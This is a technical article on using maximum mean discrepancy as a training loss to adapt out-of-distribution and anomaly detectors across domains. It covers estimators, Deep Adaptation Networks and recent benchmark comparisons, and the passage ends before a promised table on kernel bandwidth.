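# Maximum mean discrepancy as a training loss for out-of-distribution detection across domains

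## What maximum mean discrepancy measures and what an anomaly monitor needs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions that one can estimate from samples of each. Statisticians devised it to test whether two data sets come from the same distribution. Machine-learning researchers have since used it as a training loss. They add a term to a neural network's objective, called an alignment loss, that grows with the MMD between the vectors the network computes for data from one setting and those it computes for data from another. An anomaly monitor scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, a task that much of the literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. One reason to use an alignment loss is to move such a monitor from the setting that supplied its training data (the source domain) to a new one (the target domain).

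A monitor that works well in one place often raises false alarms in another, because normal inputs look different there. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) measures this for product-inspection detectors that compare each photograph with images of normal products. Two simple changes in image capture made these detectors score defect-free products as anomalous. Their AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input, fell by 9.7 to 34.1 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Some detectors could no longer separate good products from defective ones even within a single capture condition, which changing the threshold cannot fix. For others, the scores shifted between conditions, which a separate threshold for each condition might fix. These results come from one benchmark with synthetic shifts,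 so the exact figures may not hold in a real factory.

The same problem occurs in data that don't come from cameras. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, give the example of a social network in which someone's circle of friends grows. The new link is normal, but the detector marks it as an anomaly because it departs from the training pattern. Checking false alarms takes time, and Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, warn that even a fairly small false-positive rate can also lead users to ignore a malware detector's warnings.

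### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Researchers distinguish changes in how inputs look from changes in what they are. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), that leaves the relation of label to input, P(y|x), unchanged. Semantic shift is the appearance of labels that were absent from the training data. A blurry photograph of a dog, an example from *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), is still a photograph of a dog. Most monitors should therefore ignore the blur but raise an alarm for an unknown kind of object. A monitor that reacts to blur, a new scanner or a darker room will flag nearly every input in the new setting, so its alarms will not show which inputs are anomalous.

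*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied too heavily on covariate shift, although they were designed to detect semantic shift. This went unnoticed on the usual benchmarks because most test images of unknown classes also differed in style from the training images.

Some users want both kinds flagged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, which may have been trained on every category it encounters and still perform worse, so a warning would be useful. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a covariate shift can be bad enough to make the classification task ill-posed, in which case the right response is to discard the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many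 users would rather have a model handle mild shifts, such as images from a different hospital, than flag them. Part of the disagreement arises because the papers consider shifts of different severity, but there is no generally accepted line between mild and disabling shifts.

Anyone who aligns a monitor to a target domain has already decided that the look of the new domain is normal. To the extent that the alignment works, the monitor will no longer warn them that the setting has changed. Alignment is also only one of several remedies. In its survey of earlier work, *NFAD* (2026) lists adaptation to the target domain, training on artificially altered images, and learning invariant features.

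### From a kernel to a distance

A network's encoder turns an input into a vector, called the input's features. MMD can compare inputs directly, but when used as an alignment loss it compares their features.

It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the distance over which two points still count as similar, and a poor choice can make everything below useless in practice.

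Next, take a distribution P and any location t, and average the similarity between t and the points that P produces: μ_P(t) = E k(x, t). Doing this for every t gives a smooth landscape, high where P puts much of its mass. This function is the mean embedding of P. MMD is the distance between the landscapes of two distributions, measured in the space of functions that the kernel generates (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the standard reference, show that the squared distance multiplies out into three averages:

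MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest gap between the mean of a function under P and its mean under Q, over all functions of at most unit size in the kernel's space.

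A distance of zero implies that P and Q are equal only for some kernels. With the product kernel k(x, y) = xy on the real line, the embedding retains only the mean, so the uniform distributions on {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} are at distance zero. A polynomial kernel of degree two also retains the variance, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (roughly, heavier or lighter tails). Kernels that give every distribution a different mean embedding, such as the Gaussian kernel, are called characteristic.

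If the MMD is zero, every function in the kernel's space has the same average under P as under Q. On a closed and bounded domain, functions in a Gaussian kernel's space can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so every continuous function must also have the same average under P and Q. Two distributions that give every continuous function the same average are identical, so P and Q are the same distribution.

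### Estimating it from a batch

In practice there are m points x₁, …, x_m from one domain and n points y₁, …, y_n from the other. The simplest estimate replaces each expectation by an average over all pairs, including the pairs of a point with itself:

(1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This is the biased estimate of MMD². The unbiased one leaves the self-pairs out and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

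(1/m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Both are quadratic estimators: their cost grows with the square of the number of points.

For example, let the first set be 0 and 1, the second be 2 and 3, and the kernel be Gaussian with σ = 1. The kernel value is 1 at distance zero, 0.607 at distance one, 0.135 at distance two and 0.011 at distance three. The four ordered pairs within the first set have an average similarity of (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the second set has the same average. Across the sets, the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the average similarity is 0.222. The biased estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs, which lowers each within-set average to 0.607 and the estimate to 0.77.

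If we instead split the same four points into {0, 2} and {1, 3}, the biased estimate falls to 0.22, which looks sensible for two interleaved sets, but the unbiased estimate is −0.64. Although a squared distance cannot be negative, an unbiased estimate of a true value of zero must sometimes be negative for its average to be zero.

The biased estimate never goes below zero, and the price is that it does not average zero when nothing differs. Take two batches of size m from one distribution, with a kernel for which k(x, x) = 1. In each within-set sum, m of the m² terms are self-pairs worth 1, and the other m(m−1) average E k, the expected similarity of two independent points. Each within-set average is therefore 1/m + (1 − 1/m) E k in expectation. Adding two of these and subtracting 2 E k leaves

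(2/m)(1 − E k).

Gretton and colleagues derive the same expression while bounding the bias. With batches of 32 and an average similarity of one half, it equals about 0.031, so if a biased MMD loss levels off at 0.03 during training, the two domains may already match.

It pays to check which formula a piece of software uses, since published versions vary. Berruz Chungata and colleagues print as unbiased a formula that drops the self-pairs and still divides by the full n² and m². For two equal batches from one distribution, that version averages −(2/m) E k, so it errs in the other direction. (Their experiments ran on an existing software library, so the slip may be confined to the page.)

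Small batches also limit what a low value can establish. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) proves that in the worst case no estimator of MMD has an error that shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size, a rate that the usual estimators already reach. Halving the error thus takes about four times the data. In an example from Gretton and colleagues, m² points are drawn from P, and Q picks uniformly among those points. P can be continuous while Q covers only a finite list of points, yet more often than not m draws from Q contain no repeats and are then indistinguishable from m draws from P. The guarantee that comes with a characteristic kernel applies to whole distributions and does not extend to a batch of 32.

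### A statistic that finds differences, a loss that removes them

Gretton and colleagues built MMD for a two-sample test, which rejects the hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution if the MMD between them is too large. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and two samples of size m, one of their thresholds on the biased MMD (unsquared) is √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))), where α is the tolerated rate of false rejections. At m = 32 and α = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.86, while the largest possible MMD is about 1.41. The threshold is very cautious because it holds for any distribution. Gretton and colleagues also give a sharper test that estimates how the statistic varies when the two distributions are equal.

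Several detectors use the idea in this original sense, treating a large discrepancy as a warning. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares a batch's average activations in a trained network with those of the training data. With batches of only four images, it separated photographs of house numbers from everyday objects at 99.9% AUROC. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) computes MMD between a language model's answer and further answers sampled at ten levels of randomness, and treats a sharp dip in the resulting curve as a sign of a made-up answer. Its best variants reached AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.75 on three models.

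An alignment loss uses the same formula for the opposite purpose. *Learning unbiased features* (2014), an early example, treats the test statistic as a measure of bias in a representation and trains the network to make it small. Training pulls together each pair of points from different domains and pushes apart each pair from the same domain, with a force that depends on the kernel's slope. With a Gaussian kernel, the force is strongest when the points are one bandwidth apart and fades toward zero at larger distances.

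An encoder that sends every input to the same vector also brings this loss to zero, so MMD cannot be the whole objective. Deep Adaptation Networks (DAN), for instance, add it to a classification loss on labelled source data. Using the biased estimate slightly encourages such shrinkage because its floor of (2/m)(1 − E k) falls as points become more similar. Training can therefore reduce the loss by packing all features closer together, whether or not the domains differ. The effect is weak in large batches, but a monitor that measures distances between features is more vulnerable to it than a classifier is.

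### What the monitor computes, and how papers grade it

Three scores are common. The Mahalanobis distance fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to the features of normal data and scores new features z by √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), the distance from the mean in units of the data's spread. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the monitor stores the normal features and measures how far a new input's features are from the closest of them, or from the k-th closest. Reconstruction error measures how badly a network rebuilds an input after compressing it. The network is trained on normal inputs, so it is expected to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

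A one-dimensional example shows why a shift in features matters to a distance score. Suppose normal source features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm sounds beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens for 5% of normal inputs. In the target domain, normal features have the same spread but a mean of 3. The alarm now sounds for 85% of normal inputs and misses any target anomaly near 0. If alignment moves the target features back by 3 and changes nothing else, the false-alarm rate returns to 5% and the missed anomaly, now near -3, sets off the alarm. Alignment is meant to do this, but it is difficult to remove the shift without changing anything else about the features.

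AUROC might not reveal the many false alarms, because it depends only on how anomalies rank against normal inputs. If all scores in the target domain rise by the same amount, AUROC within that domain doesn't change, but the old threshold may no longer separate anomalies from normal inputs.

FPR@95 fixes a threshold, but authors set it in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats anomalies as the positive class, so the threshold flags 95% of anomalies and FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that are also flagged. Others treat normal inputs as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs and FPR@95 is the share of anomalies that are also accepted. The two figures can differ widely. If normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomaly scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2 (both bell-shaped), AUROC is 0.91, and FPR@95 is 61% on the OpenOOD convention and 25% on the other.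 Lower is better in both cases, but figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

### What "label-free" promises

The MMD alignment loss is label-free in the sense that its formula contains no class labels and no anomaly labels from the target domain, though it does require knowing which domain each sample came from. Someone must also choose the bandwidth and the penalty weight, and if they do so by checking results on labelled target data, the method as a whole still depends on target labels.

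Even a "label-free" method restricts what the target data can contain. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes domain adaptation as a set of techniques for covariate shift that keep the same semantic categories. Unlabelled data from a working system are not guaranteed to meet this condition, because they may already contain the faults or intrusions the monitor is meant to find.

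Suppose a share π of the target data are anomalies with distribution A, and the rest are normal data with distribution N. The mean embedding of the target data is then (1 − π)μ_N + πμ_A. Even if the normal target features match the source perfectly, the loss is still π² × MMD²(N, A). As long as the normal data stay matched, the encoder can reduce this loss only by making anomalies look more like normal inputs. At a contamination rate of 5%, the factor π² is 1/400, so the effect may be slight next to that of the other terms in the objective. At 30%, the factor is 36 times as large.

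Harmless differences in the mix of data have a similar effect. If a factory's source data contain two products in equal numbers and its target data contain mostly one of them, an encoder that represents both products correctly still has a positive loss, and training will push it to make their representations more alike.

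## Deep Adaptation Networks and how their loss performs now

Researchers used MMD to align domains before deep networks became standard. In 2011 Pan and colleagues published transfer component analysis, which projects fixed input features onto a few directions, much as principal component analysis does, and uses an MMD penalty to pick directions along which the two domains overlap. In 2014 Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues put the penalty inside a neural network. Their method, *Deep Domain Confusion*, adds one layer near the top of an image classifier and trains the network to classify source images while keeping MMD small at that layer. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Adaptation Network (DAN), which aligns several layers at once and replaces the single kernel with a weighted mixture of kernels. Researchers still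 run the family of losses named after DAN as baselines in 2026.

DAN is trained on labelled images from the source domain and unlabelled images of the same categories from the target domain. The goal is to classify the target images correctly.

### What DAN freezes, fine-tunes and aligns

Long and colleagues started from AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones (fc6 to fc8), already trained on the large ImageNet collection. Yosinski and colleagues had found in 2014 that the early layers of such a network compute general features, useful for many tasks, while the late layers specialise in their own data set and transfer badly to a different one. DAN's treatment of each layer follows from this:

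- It freezes conv1 to conv3, whose features are general. The data sets were also too small to retrain everything.
- It fine-tunes conv4 and conv5, whose features transfer slightly less well.
- It trains fc6 to fc8 with an MMD penalty at each layer, because these are the layers that transfer worst.

The full objective is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (MMD²₆ + MMD²₇ + MMD²₈).

Here J is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction θ(xᵢ) for a labelled source image and its label yᵢ. MMD²₆ is the squared MMD between source and target features at fc6, and the terms for the other two layers are defined the same way. The weight λ sets the trade-off between classification loss and alignment. Long and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 2 on two transfers, and accuracy on the target rose and then fell as λ increased.

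The output of fc8 is a vector of class probabilities, so the last penalty compares the network's predictions in the two domains. Long and colleagues argue that aligning the classifier along with the features also helps when the relation between features and labels has changed. But if the target domain contains the classes in different proportions, a penalty on fc8 pushes the predicted proportions towards those of the source, as in the factory with two products. Long and colleagues do not discuss this drawback.

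They support the objective with a bound on the error rate in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + 2 MMD + C.

Training reduces the first two terms on the right. The constant C includes the error of the best single classifier for both domains, which nobody can measure without target labels. If no single classifier does well on both domains, the bound allows a high target error even when the MMD is small.

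### The linear-time estimator and one training step

Long and colleagues wanted an estimate that is cheaper than the quadratic ones and splits into separate terms for gradient descent, so they put the data into groups of four, two source points s₁ and s₂ and two target points t₁ and t₂, and computed for each group

g = k(s₁, s₂) + k(t₁, t₂) − k(s₁, t₂) − k(s₂, t₁).

The average of g over the groups is an unbiased estimate of MMD², and the number of kernel evaluations it requires grows in proportion to the number of points. With 32 images from each domain, there are 16 groups and the estimate takes 64 kernel evaluations, while the unbiased quadratic estimate takes 2,016.

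The linear-time estimate is noisier than the quadratic one because it depends on how the points are grouped. In the earlier example, the source points are 0 and 1, the target points are 2 and 3, and σ = 1. If t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 3, then g is 0.60. If the target points arrive in the other order, g is 0.94. The mean of the two is 0.77, which matches the unbiased quadratic estimate. In general, averaging the linear-time estimate over every possible grouping gives the quadratic estimate, so its variance is never lower than the quadratic estimate's. The saving in computation matters for an estimate over a whole data set. For a batch of 32, it is negligible on current hardware, and comparing all pairs is the better choice.

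One step of DAN training then runs as follows.

1. Draw equal, even numbers of labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and put them into groups of two and two.
2. Pass all the images through the same network and keep the outputs of fc6, fc7 and fc8.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the source images.
4. At each of the three layers, compute g for every group with that layer's current kernel, and average over the groups.
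5. Add up the three averages, multiply by λ, and add the result to the cross-entropy.
6. Backpropagate and update conv4 to fc8, with a learning rate ten times higher at fc8, which starts from random weights. Leave conv1 to conv3 alone.
7. Hold the network fixed and recompute the kernel weights at each aligned layer.

Long and colleagues alternate between updating the network (steps 1 to 6) and updating the kernel (step 7). The target images affect training only through step 4, and the method uses no target labels.

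### Kernel weights as an opponent

DAN's kernel is a mixture k = β₁k₁ + … + β₃₃k₃₃ of 33 Gaussian kernels that differ only in bandwidth. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. To set them, DAN estimates MMD² separately with each kernel, giving a vector d, and estimates the covariance matrix Q of the 33 values of g. It then finds the weights that minimise

βᵀ(Q + εI)β subject to dᵀβ = 1 and β ≥ 0,

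with ε = 0.001 to keep the problem well behaved. The constraint fixes the estimated discrepancy at 1 and the minimisation makes that estimate as steady as possible. Rescaling the weights afterwards so that they sum to one leaves the ratio of discrepancy to noise unchanged. The result is the mixture under which a two-sample test would most readily tell the domains apart. (The paper prints this criterion with the variance in the denominator. The program above solves the version with the standard deviation.)

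Suppose there are only two kernels, with uncorrelated estimates. One gives an MMD² of 0.2 with variance 0.04, and the other gives 0.1 with variance 0.01. Ignoring ε, each weight is proportional to the discrepancy divided by the variance, so the weights are one third and two thirds. The second kernel gets more weight despite its smaller discrepancy because its estimate is more reliable.

Training therefore adjusts the kernel weights to make the domains easier to distinguish and the encoder to make them harder to distinguish. Long and colleagues call this a minimax problem, which is slightly loose because the kernel step maximises a ratio while the network step reduces only its numerator. Domain-adversarial training, which appears in the comparisons below, uses the same idea with a much stronger adversary, a second neural network that is trained to predict each sample's domain from its features.

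Many later losses that are called DAN, or cite it, leave out the step that adjusts the kernel weights. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, average Gaussian kernels over several bandwidths. Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, do the same in an alignment loss for time series and cite DAN for the mixture. With fixed equal weights, training is an ordinary minimisation, but the loss can no longer give more weight to whatever difference remains between the domains. If they still differ at a scale that only one of 33 kernels can detect, an equal average divides that kernel's contribution by 33 throughout training.

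But the kernel step needs a lot of data. The covariance matrix of 33 kernels has 561 distinct entries. Long and colleagues estimate it from one difference for every four source images, so a batch of 32 source images supplies eight differences. Running the step on single batches would mostly fit noise, which may be one reason later implementations dropped it.

### The original results on Office-31

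Long and colleagues tested DAN mainly on Office-31, a collection of 4,652 images in 31 categories. The images come from three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam photographs and digital SLR photographs. Each ordered pair of domains gives one transfer task, for six in all. In each task, the network trained on all the labelled source images and used all the target images, without their labels, for alignment. It was then scored on its accuracy on those same target images, whereas a deployed monitor must handle later inputs that were not available for alignment.

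Three cut-down versions of DAN separate the effect of aligning several layers from the effect of using several kernels. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Aligned layers | Kernels | Amazon to webcam | Mean of six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned AlexNet | none | none | 61.6 | 70.1 |
| Deep Domain Confusion | one added layer | one | 61.8 | 70.6 |
| DAN, fc7 only | fc7 | many | 63.2 | 71.1 |
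| DAN, fc8 only | fc8 | many | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| DAN, single kernel | fc6 to fc8 | one | 63.3 | 71.5 |
| DAN | fc6 to fc8 | many | 68.5 | 72.9 |

Long and colleagues conclude that both components matter about equally. The averages support this, though much of the support comes from the Amazon-to-webcam transfer, where full DAN beats the single-kernel version by 5.2 points. Over the other five transfers, its mean lead is about 0.7 points, with standard errors on individual transfers between 0.2 and 0.7. A second benchmark, with ten categories, gave a similar ordering, with AlexNet at 84.0%, the cut-down versions at 85.4% to 86.4%, and DAN at 87.3%.

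The ablations also don't test the minimax step separately. The single-kernel version removes both the other bandwidths and the learned weights, and no version keeps all 33 kernels with equal weights. The gain may have come entirely from using several bandwidths, in which case the later simplification would not reduce performance.

Alignment improved accuracy much less than a good encoder or a few labels did. Transfer component analysis averaged 27.3% on the same six transfers, far below AlexNet with no alignment. In a separate test with fewer source images, DAN scored 66.0% from Amazon to webcam without target labels and 85.7% with three labelled target images per category. Its predecessor, Deep Domain Confusion, rose from 59.4% to 84.1%. The three labels per category added 20 to 25 points and reduced DAN's lead from 6.6 points to 1.6.

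DAN also did not make the domains indistinguishable. Long and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which domain an image came from. It was most accurate on AlexNet's features, less accurate on DAN's, and least accurate on the raw images. Training a network to separate categories apparently also increases the differences between domains, and on these data the MMD penalty removed only part of that increase.

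DAN penalises each layer separately, so it compares the two domains' fc7 features and their predictions, but not which predictions go with which features. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (Long, Zhu, Wang and Jordan, 2017) replaces the sum over layers with one MMD on all the chosen layers together. Its kernel multiplies the similarities of two images at each layer, so the images count as similar only if they are similar at every layer. The loss uses predictions in place of the missing target labels and is meant to match features and labels jointly. The same weights compute the predictions from the features in both domains, so an exact match of the fc7 features would also match the predictions and their pairing with the features. The joint loss can therefore help only because real matches are inexact, and it depends on the network's guesses about target labels being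 mostly right.

### MMD against other adaptation methods

AlexNet has long been obsolete, and more recent comparisons better show how the loss performs with current encoders. The 2026 comparisons below measure only classification. Every test input belongs to a class the network trained on, so the scores do not show whether an aligned network can still detect inputs from unknown classes.

Features that work well for classification can still work badly for monitoring. Suppose a classifier separates two classes at 0 on a single feature, and source inputs of the class above 0 lie around 3. Target inputs of that class that land at 9 still get the right label, but a monitor that measures distance from the source features will flag them all. If alignment moves an unknown object to 3, the monitor will miss it, and classification accuracy will not change because the test set contains no unknown objects.

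Lalor and colleagues compared DAN with six other methods for identifying isotopes from gamma spectra, which record the energies of photons from a radioactive source. Real labelled spectra are expensive, so they trained on simulated ones. In two scenarios, the target spectra came from real handheld detectors (lanthanum bromide and sodium iodide), and each spectrum came from one of 32 isotopes. In a third, the target spectra came from a second, more detailed simulator and mixed up to 14 of 55 isotopes. They tried five network architectures, ran each combination ten times, and started every adapted model from one trained only on source data. Their DAN aligns only the penultimate layer, weights the kernels equally, and uses all pairs of points, so it is closer to Deep Domain Confusion with extra bandwidths than to the 2015 method.

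The table shows the mean of the five architectures' published scores. For the real detectors, the score is accuracy. For the simulated target, it measures how closely the predicted isotope proportions match the true ones. In both cases, 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | What it adds to source training | Simulated target | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | nothing | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
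| DAN | MMD between features | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DANN | an opposing network that guesses the domain | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ADDA | a separate target encoder with such an opponent | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DeepCORAL | matching of feature covariances | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SimCLR | agreement between noisy copies of a spectrum | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepJDOT | cheapest pairing of source and target spectra | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
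| Mean Teacher | stable predictions under noise | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On the two real detectors, DAN came second on average to domain-adversarial training (DANN), and it raised the mean accuracy of all five architectures on each detector. The gains ranged from 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs, to 17 points. Of the 15 combinations of scenario and architecture, DANN was best in eight, DAN in four and DeepCORAL in two. In the remaining one, a convolutional network on the simulated target, no adaptation method beat source-only training.

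DAN's average on the simulated target did not change because gains on some networks offset drops on others. DAN improved all three transformer networks by 0.014 to 0.029, but lowered the multilayer perceptron from 0.623 to 0.592 and the convolutional network from 0.635 to 0.607. Run-to-run standard deviations for these two networks were 0.004 or less, so random variation does not explain the drops. Adding an MMD penalty can therefore make a classifier worse, even after Lalor and colleagues searched 100 hyperparameter settings for each method and architecture.

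The real-detector tasks are also easy. A model trained on labelled target data reached 100% on both, which Lalor and colleagues attribute to strong signals and single isotopes. On the simulated target, such a model scored about 0.89, and no adapted model scored above 0.70. The target validation data also still had isotope labels, and if the search for settings used those labels, the reported gains are larger than someone without target labels should expect.

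Plots of source and target features are weak evidence of how well a detector will work in its new setting. For one of the transformers, Lalor and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the features before and after domain-adversarial training. With the simulated target, source and target points overlapped more after training, but the score rose only from 0.653 to 0.691. With lanthanum bromide, the maps hardly improved, but accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.898.

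### Whether the variant of the loss matters

If DAN, plain MMD and covariance matching perform about the same, choosing among them is not worth much effort. Ott and Mutschler provide a broad test, comparing about 30 methods on time series from phones, watches and other sensors, with three network architectures. They trained on each pair of source and target domains five times with different random seeds. Their main results cover HHAR (recognising activities from motion sensors), an EEG data set and uWave (hand gestures).

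On the three architectures, a DAN-style loss beat kernel MMD by 8.2, 4.8 and 7.0 points of accuracy on HHAR, and by 3.0, 1.3 and 7.6 points on uWave. On EEG, the gaps were only 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0 points. Deep CORAL, which matches only covariances, beat the DAN-style loss in all six HHAR and EEG comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. This comparison omits Deep CORAL's uWave results because all six figures match another method's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error.

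Five-seed means alone do not show which of these gaps exceed seed noise. The gamma-spectroscopy results give a rough scale, since adapted models there often varied by 2 to 3 percentage points between runs on real detectors. If runs varied by 3 points here too, the difference between two five-run means would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. By that measure, the DAN-style lead over kernel MMD on HHAR is probably real, while the EEG differences among MMD, CORAL and DAN could be entirely or almost entirely noise. This noise estimate is probably too high, because each figure also averages over many pairs of domains, but it comes from different data and should not carry much weight.

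More surprisingly, linear MMD, which compares only the means of the features, did at least as well as kernel MMD in seven of the nine combinations and trailed by less than 0.2 points in the other two. On HHAR it led by 3.0 to 6.9 points. A badly scaled kernel or a poorly chosen penalty weight could cancel the Gaussian kernel's theoretical advantage, so the choice of loss may matter less than its settings.

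Ott and Mutschler's own method, CPDA, aligns the domains class by class, using the network's predictions as provisional target labels. It also compares the order and frequency content of the features over time. They report that CPDA gave the best result in five of the nine combinations. On HHAR with a convolutional network it reached 81.8%, against 72.1% for the DAN-style loss and 76.9% for domain-adversarial training. Matching by class can also fail badly. DSAN, an earlier method that computes MMD within classes, scored 91.9% on uWave with one architecture and 13.1% with another. Provisional labels are a further problem for a monitor, because every target input is assigned to a known class even if it belongs to none.

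### MMD as one term among six

Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked how much MMD contributes as part of a larger objective in *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*. The task is to identify nine mosquito species from the sound of their wings. The official baseline for the data has a balanced accuracy (its accuracy on each species, averaged over all nine) of 0.881 under recording conditions it was trained on and 0.175 under new ones. Gong and colleagues used six loss terms to train a small network on the output of Perch 2.0, a network pretrained on animal sounds, whose weights they kept fixed.

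This differs from DAN in what the loss aligns. The test protocol withholds one recording condition for each species, and the MMD term compares the training conditions with one another, without any recordings from the withheld combinations. The hope is that whatever the training conditions have in common will also hold at a new site. (The paper writes the term as acting on the fixed Perch output. A penalty there could not change anything, so it must in practice act on features inside the small network.)

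The full objective scored 0.305. When Gong and colleagues removed one term at a time, removing MMD lowered the score by 0.092, many times the variation between seeds of about 0.008. Removing any of the other four auxiliary terms changed the score by 0.010 or less. Those terms were CORAL, two auxiliary classification tasks (genus and recording condition), and a contrastive loss that pulls recordings of the same species together.

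The figure of 0.092 somewhat overstates what MMD adds. Without MMD, the remaining terms scored 0.213, below the 0.232 of species classification alone, so part of the drop comes from harm that the other terms do when MMD is absent. Gong and colleagues suspect that CORAL, which had a high weight, caused this harm. Adding only MMD to species classification raised the score from 0.232 to 0.296, a gain of 0.064. A plain linear classifier on the Perch output scored 0.241.

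The gain is still notable because the numbers of each species differ greatly between conditions, and MMD penalises that harmless difference along with the harmful ones. At the weight of 0.25 that Gong and colleagues used, the benefit evidently outweighed the damage.

The result may not carry over to other encoders. Dropping MMD lowered the score by 0.070 on BEATs, a general audio model, and by 0.048 on BirdAVES, a model of animal sound. On HuBERT, a speech model, the drop was 0.015, with overlapping error ranges, and MMD alone did not match the full objective. Gong and colleagues tested whether alignment helps good encoders most and rejected the idea. The pattern was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for stronger encoders' higher starting scores, which make any proportional effect look larger. On a second data set, of birdsong, the raw pattern was reversed. They also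 cite a study by Tran and colleagues of sentiment classification with fixed text encoders, where the benefit of MMD shrank from 0.133 to 0.021 as the encoder's pretraining covered more of the target domain, leaving less for alignment to correct.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether the trained classifier's confidence could identify its mistakes under new conditions, which is closer to what a monitor does. For one trained model, confidence separated correct from incorrect species labels with an AUROC of 0.671. The model misclassified all 40 recordings of *Anopheles dirus*, a malaria mosquito, with an average confidence of 0.733, about the same as when it was right. They did not repeat the check on a model without MMD, so the experiment doesn't show whether alignment made the confidence scores better or worse.

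## Choosing the kernel and fixing its bandwidth on development data

A badly chosen bandwidth may explain why kernel MMD did no better than linear MMD in most of Ott and Mutschler's comparisons. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025), which uses MMD to adapt networks that infer the parameters of simulations, calls the kernel the most important hyperparameter of an MMD loss. For Gaussian features, a short calculation gives the bandwidth's exact effect.

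### Two bell curves

Suppose the source and target features are both Gaussian in d dimensions, with standard deviation s in every direction and means a distance δ apart. The difference z between two independent points is then also Gaussian, with variance 2s² in each coordinate. Its mean is zero if the points come from the same domain and has length δ if they come from different domains. Each average in the MMD formula is therefore the expected value of exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²) for a Gaussian z. Multiplying the two exponentials and completing the square gives, for a mean of length μ,

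E exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²) = (σ²/(σ² + 2s²))^(d/2) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + 2s²))).

Adding the two within-domain averages (μ = 0) and subtracting twice the cross-domain average (μ = δ) leaves

MMD² = 2 (σ²/(σ² + 2s²))^(d/2) × (1 − exp(−δ²/(2(σ² + 2s²)))).

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) proves a more general version for any covariance matrix that the two domains share. The factor with the power d/2 is the average similarity of two points from the same domain, and it is close to zero when σ is too small. The factor in the last bracket is the fraction of that similarity lost when the domains' means move apart, and it is close to zero when σ is too large.

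The table uses one dimension, with s = 1 and δ = 2. The slope is the rate at which MMD² falls as the means move closer together, and it drives the alignment. The next column shows how many standard errors DAN's linear-time estimate lies above zero, on average, with 32 points from each domain. The last column is for a different shift, in which the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The formulas for the last two columns come from *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017).

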